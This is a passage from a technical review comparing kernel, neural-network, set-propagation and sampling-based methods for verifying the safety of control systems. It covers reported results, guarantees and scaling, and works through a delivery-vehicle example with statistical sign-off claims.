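The table lists the highest dimension shown for each method, and some of these records depend on special structure. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, trained networks on a system with up to 500 state variables. At that size, the system has one publisher and 499 subscribers, and each subscriber responds only to the publisher and its own control. For set propagation, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports run times for one quadrotor with 12 state variables and for six quadrotors with 72 in total.

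| Method | What one must have | What the claim covers | Adversarial disturbance | Highest dimension shown | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | Simulator, or a machine one can reset | A share of runs under one policy | Only the simulated opponent | No limit in principle | Hundreds to millions of runs | Misses rare collisions |
| Grid corrected by a Gaussian process | Equations and rollouts | An error estimate at each state, without proof | In the grid; one opponent in the rollouts | 3 | Grid solution and 1,000 rollouts | Opponent's mistakes hide the policy's |
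| Network as safe set, tested by rollouts | Equations or a simulator | A share of the starting states | In training, but not in the proof | 20 with an opponent; 500 with the structure above | Minutes to hours | Thin bands of unsafe states near the boundary |
| Network checked by a solver | Equations | Every state in the domain | Not in the tests | 6, for a fixed backup policy | Minutes to hours | No proof for larger networks |
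| Set propagation | Weights, equations, disturbance limits | Every starting state and permitted disturbance | Yes, within the limits | 72, for six quadrotors | Under a second to an hour | Sets grow until the proof fails |
| Kernel estimate of the safety probability | Transitions | No usable finite-sample claim | No | 1,020,000, for separate quadrotors and one step | Seconds, growing with the cube of the data | Meaningless values where data are missing |
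| Kernel outline of reachable states | End states of runs | No usable finite-sample claim | No | 12 | Seconds | Misses rarely visited states |
| Kernel barrier certificate | Transitions, norm bound, radius | Every initial state, the noise and the data | No | 3 | A second to 94 minutes | Nobody knows the confidence of the radius |
| Gaussian process model with cells | Transitions, noise level, norm bound | Every state in a cell | No | 2 | Up to 91 hours | Ranges too wide to decide |

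### A kernel and a network on the same double integrator

At least one published experiment runs both kinds of method on the same problem. *Stochastic Reachability of Uncontrolled Systems via Probability Measures* (Sivaramakrishnan, Sivaramakrishnan et al., 2023) estimates the safety probability of a double integrator with a neural network and with a kernel method, and compares both with dynamic programming.

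The neural network was trained on 5,000 random states, with 2,000 continuations simulated from each. The training target for each state was the share of its continuations that succeeded, which had a standard error of at most 0.011. The kernel method used 10,201 samples.

When the noise had a variance of 0.01, the kernel estimate closely matched the dynamic programming result, but the network did not fit the steep drop in probability at the edge of the safe set well. The network came closer to the dynamic programming result when the variance was 0.1.

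The second result compares amounts of data as well as methods, because the network had about a thousand times as many samples. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tried to give the kernel method the same 10 million samples, but it ran out of memory. The full kernel matrix would take 800 terabytes. More noise also makes a single transition less informative, which probably hurts the kernel method because it cannot average 2,000 continuations from each state.

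This network learns a probability from simulated runs, whereas DeepReach learns a worst case from equations. No published experiment seems to compare a kernel method with a DeepReach-type network on a game with an opponent.

### Why the pursuit-evasion results give no ranking

Kernel and neural methods have both been tested on the pursuit game, but their published results can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Vertovec and colleagues report a root-mean-square value error of 0.016 after the Gaussian process correction. Givens and colleagues report the share of unsafe states that their networks call safe, and the share of runs that end in a collision. Neither kind of figure can be calculated from the other, because a value error of 0.016 is harmless far from the boundary of the tube but can cause a collision next to it.

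Park and Tu's results come closest to allowing a direct comparison. They use the same speeds, turn rates and collision radius as Vertovec and colleagues, and report a relative value error of 0.027 for their network, defined as the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square value. The value is never above the present gap and never below $-0.25$, so its root mean square over the playing area is at most about 0.60. The absolute error is therefore at most about 0.016, the same figure as for the Gaussian process.

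The agreement is a coincidence, because the two figures measure different errors:

- Vertovec and colleagues let the evader win outright at a distance of 1. Park and Tu have no such rule.
- Vertovec and colleagues compare each value with a rollout under the corrected policies. Park and Tu compare it with a reference solution.
- Vertovec and colleagues average over all remaining times, including short ones, at which the value hardly differs from the present gap. Park and Tu use the full horizon.

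Park and Tu's classification scores should also be read with caution. Park and Tu label a state as safe if the network's own evader survives the network's own pursuer, so the labels can share the network's mistakes. Their printed formula for precision is also the formula for recall, the share of safe states that the network recognises. If they used the usual definition of precision, their score of 1.0000 on this game means that practically no unsafe state was marked safe. If they used the printed formula, about 1.5 per cent of the states marked safe could be unsafe.

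A fair comparison would test kernel and neural methods on the same version of the game, with the same fine reference grid and the same set of strong pursuers, and would report value errors near the boundary as well as collisions. This would not take much computation, since Park and Tu's network trains in about three minutes.

### Do kernels have guarantees that networks lack?

There is a good argument for using kernel methods to verify safety-critical control policies. Given a norm bound, a kernel error band holds at every state, and a barrier certificate covers every initial state. A neural network with a small average training loss can still have a large error at some states.

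However, the kernel guarantees depend on a norm bound or a radius, and the published barrier certificates give no confidence level for the bound or radius they use. A rollout test of a trained network requires only independent draws and a system without an opponent, and solvers have proved that properties of small networks hold at every state. On present evidence, engineers can check the guarantees of neural methods more often than those of kernel methods.

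Both methods have convergence results, so these don't help in choosing between them either. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) gives convergence guarantees for DeepReach-type networks, and notes that a probabilistic guarantee for a trained network requires an additional verification step. The kernel estimate in SOCKS also converges as the amount of data grows. Neither result bounds the error of a particular trained network or of a kernel estimate from a particular dataset.

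### Do networks scale better?

Paudel and Borquez make the best case for networks. The memory and training time of DeepReach depend mainly on how complicated the value function is, and much less on the number of state variables. Wang and colleagues list a pursuit-evasion game between two drones among the applications of MADR. The game has 20 state variables, far more than any grid can handle.

Park and Tu's results support this argument and also show its limits. Their method uses the current value function to steer simulated trajectories and draws training points along them. The overlap in the table is the size of the intersection of the predicted and actual safe sets, divided by the size of their union.

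| System | State variables | Overlap | Training time (min) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pursuit game | 3 | 0.985 | 3 |
| Racing car | 7 | 0.736 | 106 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 0.954 | 87 |
| Publisher and subscribers | 40 | 0.988 | 51 |

The seven-variable car took twice as long as the 40-variable system and gave a much worse result. Park and Tu suspect that the car's equations spoil the simulated trajectories because they are very sensitive at high speed. A rival method reached an overlap of 0.960 on the car but took 306 minutes. On the 40-variable system, a network trained on uniformly drawn points had an overlap of zero.

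The number of inputs is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a neural network. For a similar racing car, Wang and colleagues replaced the seven state variables with 47 numbers that describe the car relative to the track. This cut training from ten hours to two, and the certified part of the drivable region grew from 38 to 51 per cent.

The size of the kernel matrix does not depend on the system's dimension, but the amount of data needed usually grows with it. For strongly coupled systems with more than a few variables, neural networks have performed better.

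### Do kernel methods work without assumptions?

A kernel estimator can be run without prior assumptions on the dynamics or the structure of the uncertainty, but any claim about the accuracy of its estimate needs assumptions. Thorpe and Oishi write in their paper on SOCKS that kernel methods place no such prior assumptions, yet their convergence result requires independent samples. A finite-sample bound also requires a norm bound or a radius.

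Neural methods can also work without the system's equations. *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (2024) trains networks for a vehicle with six state variables and for a four-legged robot whose equations are unavailable. For many systems, the best control is always at one of its limits, so testing each extreme control in a simulator shows which one increases the value function fastest. The simulator must be able to start from any chosen state, so logged data are not enough.

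### Plain simulation as the baseline

For a fixed policy, the first option to consider is running the closed loop many times and counting the collisions. The binomial condition then bounds the collision rate without using a kernel, norm or length scale, whether the policy is a neural network or a lookup table. The runs must be independent, and later runs must follow the same distribution of starting states and disturbances.

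Such a bound can still permit many collisions. For the racing car, Wang and colleagues allow a violation rate of 1 per cent, with a confidence of $1-10^{-10}$. A set can meet this standard with more than 9,300 collisions in a million runs. The bound also no longer applies when operating conditions change, a problem that *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) addresses.

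Kernel methods can use single transitions that do not form complete runs, so they need no simulator and no way to reset the machine. Their guarantees can also cover every initial state, whereas counting safe runs covers only a share of them. But the user has to justify a kernel and a norm bound or radius, and usually gets a much weaker guarantee, as in the barrier benchmarks.

Some newer sampling methods narrow the gap between counting and kernel methods. An ordinary test has to hold back data, because runs used to build a set cannot also test it. Pick-to-Learn removes this restriction. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, wrap it around any learning algorithm:

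1. Start from an initial design, which may come from a small separate sample.
2. Among the data not yet used, find the point that violates the requirement most, add it to the training set and refit.
3. Stop when all the unused points meet the requirement.

If the procedure picked $k$ of $N$ points, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the probability that a new point violates the requirement is at most the $\epsilon$ that solves

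$$\frac{\delta}{N}\sum_{m=k}^{N-1}\frac{\binom mk}{\binom Nk}(1-\epsilon)^{-(N-m)}=1 .$$

The bound is small when $k$ is small, because a design that depends on only a few points and also fits all the others has in effect passed a test on those others.

Paccagnan and colleagues used Pick-to-Learn to draw a set around the end states of an oscillator from 2,000 runs, using 200 of them for the initial design. At 99 per cent confidence, the average bound on the probability of ending outside the set was 3.4 per cent. By the formula, this corresponds to about 36 picked points out of the remaining 1,800. For the same bound, the set's typical area was 0.362 with Pick-to-Learn and 0.410 with split conformal prediction.

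They outlined the set with polynomials, but the theorem allows any algorithm, including the kernel outline of reachable states. An end state would have to lie inside the outline, and the worst point would be the one with the lowest $\hat F$. This would give the kernel outline the finite-sample guarantee it lacks, without assumptions about the kernel. If the length scale were too short, the procedure would have to pick most of the points, and the bad choice would be visible in the poor bound.

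A second method covers every initial state. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, assume known dynamics $f(x,d)$ and independent samples $d_i$ of the disturbance. One of their methods fits a function $h$ that is zero or less outside the safe set and satisfies

$$h(f(x,d_i))\ge\gamma\,h(x)$$

for every safe state $x$ and every sample, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A disturbance that meets this condition cannot move the system from a state with positive $h$ to an unsafe one.

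Learning theory then bounds how often a new disturbance breaks the condition. Suppose $h$ is a weighted sum of ten fixed functions, fitted to 1,000 samples. The standard bound from scenario optimisation gives 99 per cent confidence that at most 1.9 per cent of disturbances break the condition at any state. The system then stays safe over five steps with probability at least 91 per cent from every state where $h$ is positive.

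Wu and colleagues don't need a kernel or norm bound for this, but they need the equations. A solver also has to enforce the condition at all safe states, which is difficult with a large neural controller in the loop.

### One vehicle with a simulator, and one with a log

For example, suppose a delivery vehicle has three state variables, two for position and one for heading. A neural controller chooses the turn rate every 0.1 seconds, and gusts of wind disturb the motion. The vehicle must avoid touching a wall for five seconds, or 50 steps.

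Suppose first that the engineer has the equations, the network's weights and a simulator. Simulation comes first, because a single confirmed collision would end the verification. If 10,000 random runs are clean, the engineer can sign this:

> With 99.9 per cent confidence, at most 0.07 per cent of runs touch the wall within five seconds, if starting states and gusts follow the test distribution.

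Next comes set propagation, with a limit on the gusts and, if necessary, the starting set cut into boxes. If the proof succeeds, it supports a stronger claim:

In the model, no run from any listed starting state touches the wall within five seconds, with gusts up to the stated limit and a steering decision every 0.1 seconds.

Neither claim requires a kernel method, and a system with three state variables doesn't need a neural safe set either. If another vehicle might try to cause a collision, the engineer can compute the worst opponent for this controller on a grid of relative states. A Gaussian process fitted to rollout errors then helps find where the grid is unreliable. The engineer could sign off on the computed distance and the results of fresh rollouts, but could not claim a proven bound on the grid error.

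Now suppose that the engineer has only 1,000 logged transitions. The first thing to check is whether they form complete runs. If they come from 20 independent runs of 50 steps without a collision, counting still works:

> With 95 per cent confidence, at most 14 per cent of runs touch the wall within five seconds, if future runs follow the same distribution as the logged ones.

If the transitions are isolated, counting whole runs is impossible and kernel methods become useful. The conditional mean embedding gives an estimated safety probability for each starting state, but the engineer can sign it only as an estimate. A barrier certificate allows a conditional statement:

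If the true embedding is within 0.001 of the estimate, a run from any listed starting state avoids the wall with at least the certified probability.

The limit derived for barrier certificates caps the certified probability at 95 per cent for this radius and 50 steps. The radius is also the weak point. The standard formula gives a radius of about 0.1 for 1,000 transitions, and with that radius the certificate would guarantee nothing.

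An engineer often knows more about a vehicle than the log contains. If the equations and weights turn out to be available, and only the gusts are unknown, the log can supply the disturbance limit. One subtracts the model's prediction from each recorded next state and takes the largest of the 1,000 errors as the limit. With 95 per cent confidence, a new error exceeds it with probability at most 0.3 per cent, or 14 per cent over 50 steps. If set propagation succeeds with this limit, the engineer can sign:

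With 95 per cent confidence, a run from any listed starting state has at most a 14 per cent chance of touching the wall within five seconds, provided the model's errors are independent and have the same distribution in every state.

The figure is the same as for the 20 complete runs, but the claim now covers every starting state. The engineer must finalize the model before looking at these errors, since fitting it to the same data would make them look too small.

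Reducing 14 per cent to 1 per cent takes about 15,000 transitions with either method. For complete runs, that means 299 runs without a collision. Before collecting this data, the engineer can use the kernel estimate to pick a few starting states that look dangerous and test those first. The engineer must exclude these runs from the later count because its starting states must be drawn at random.
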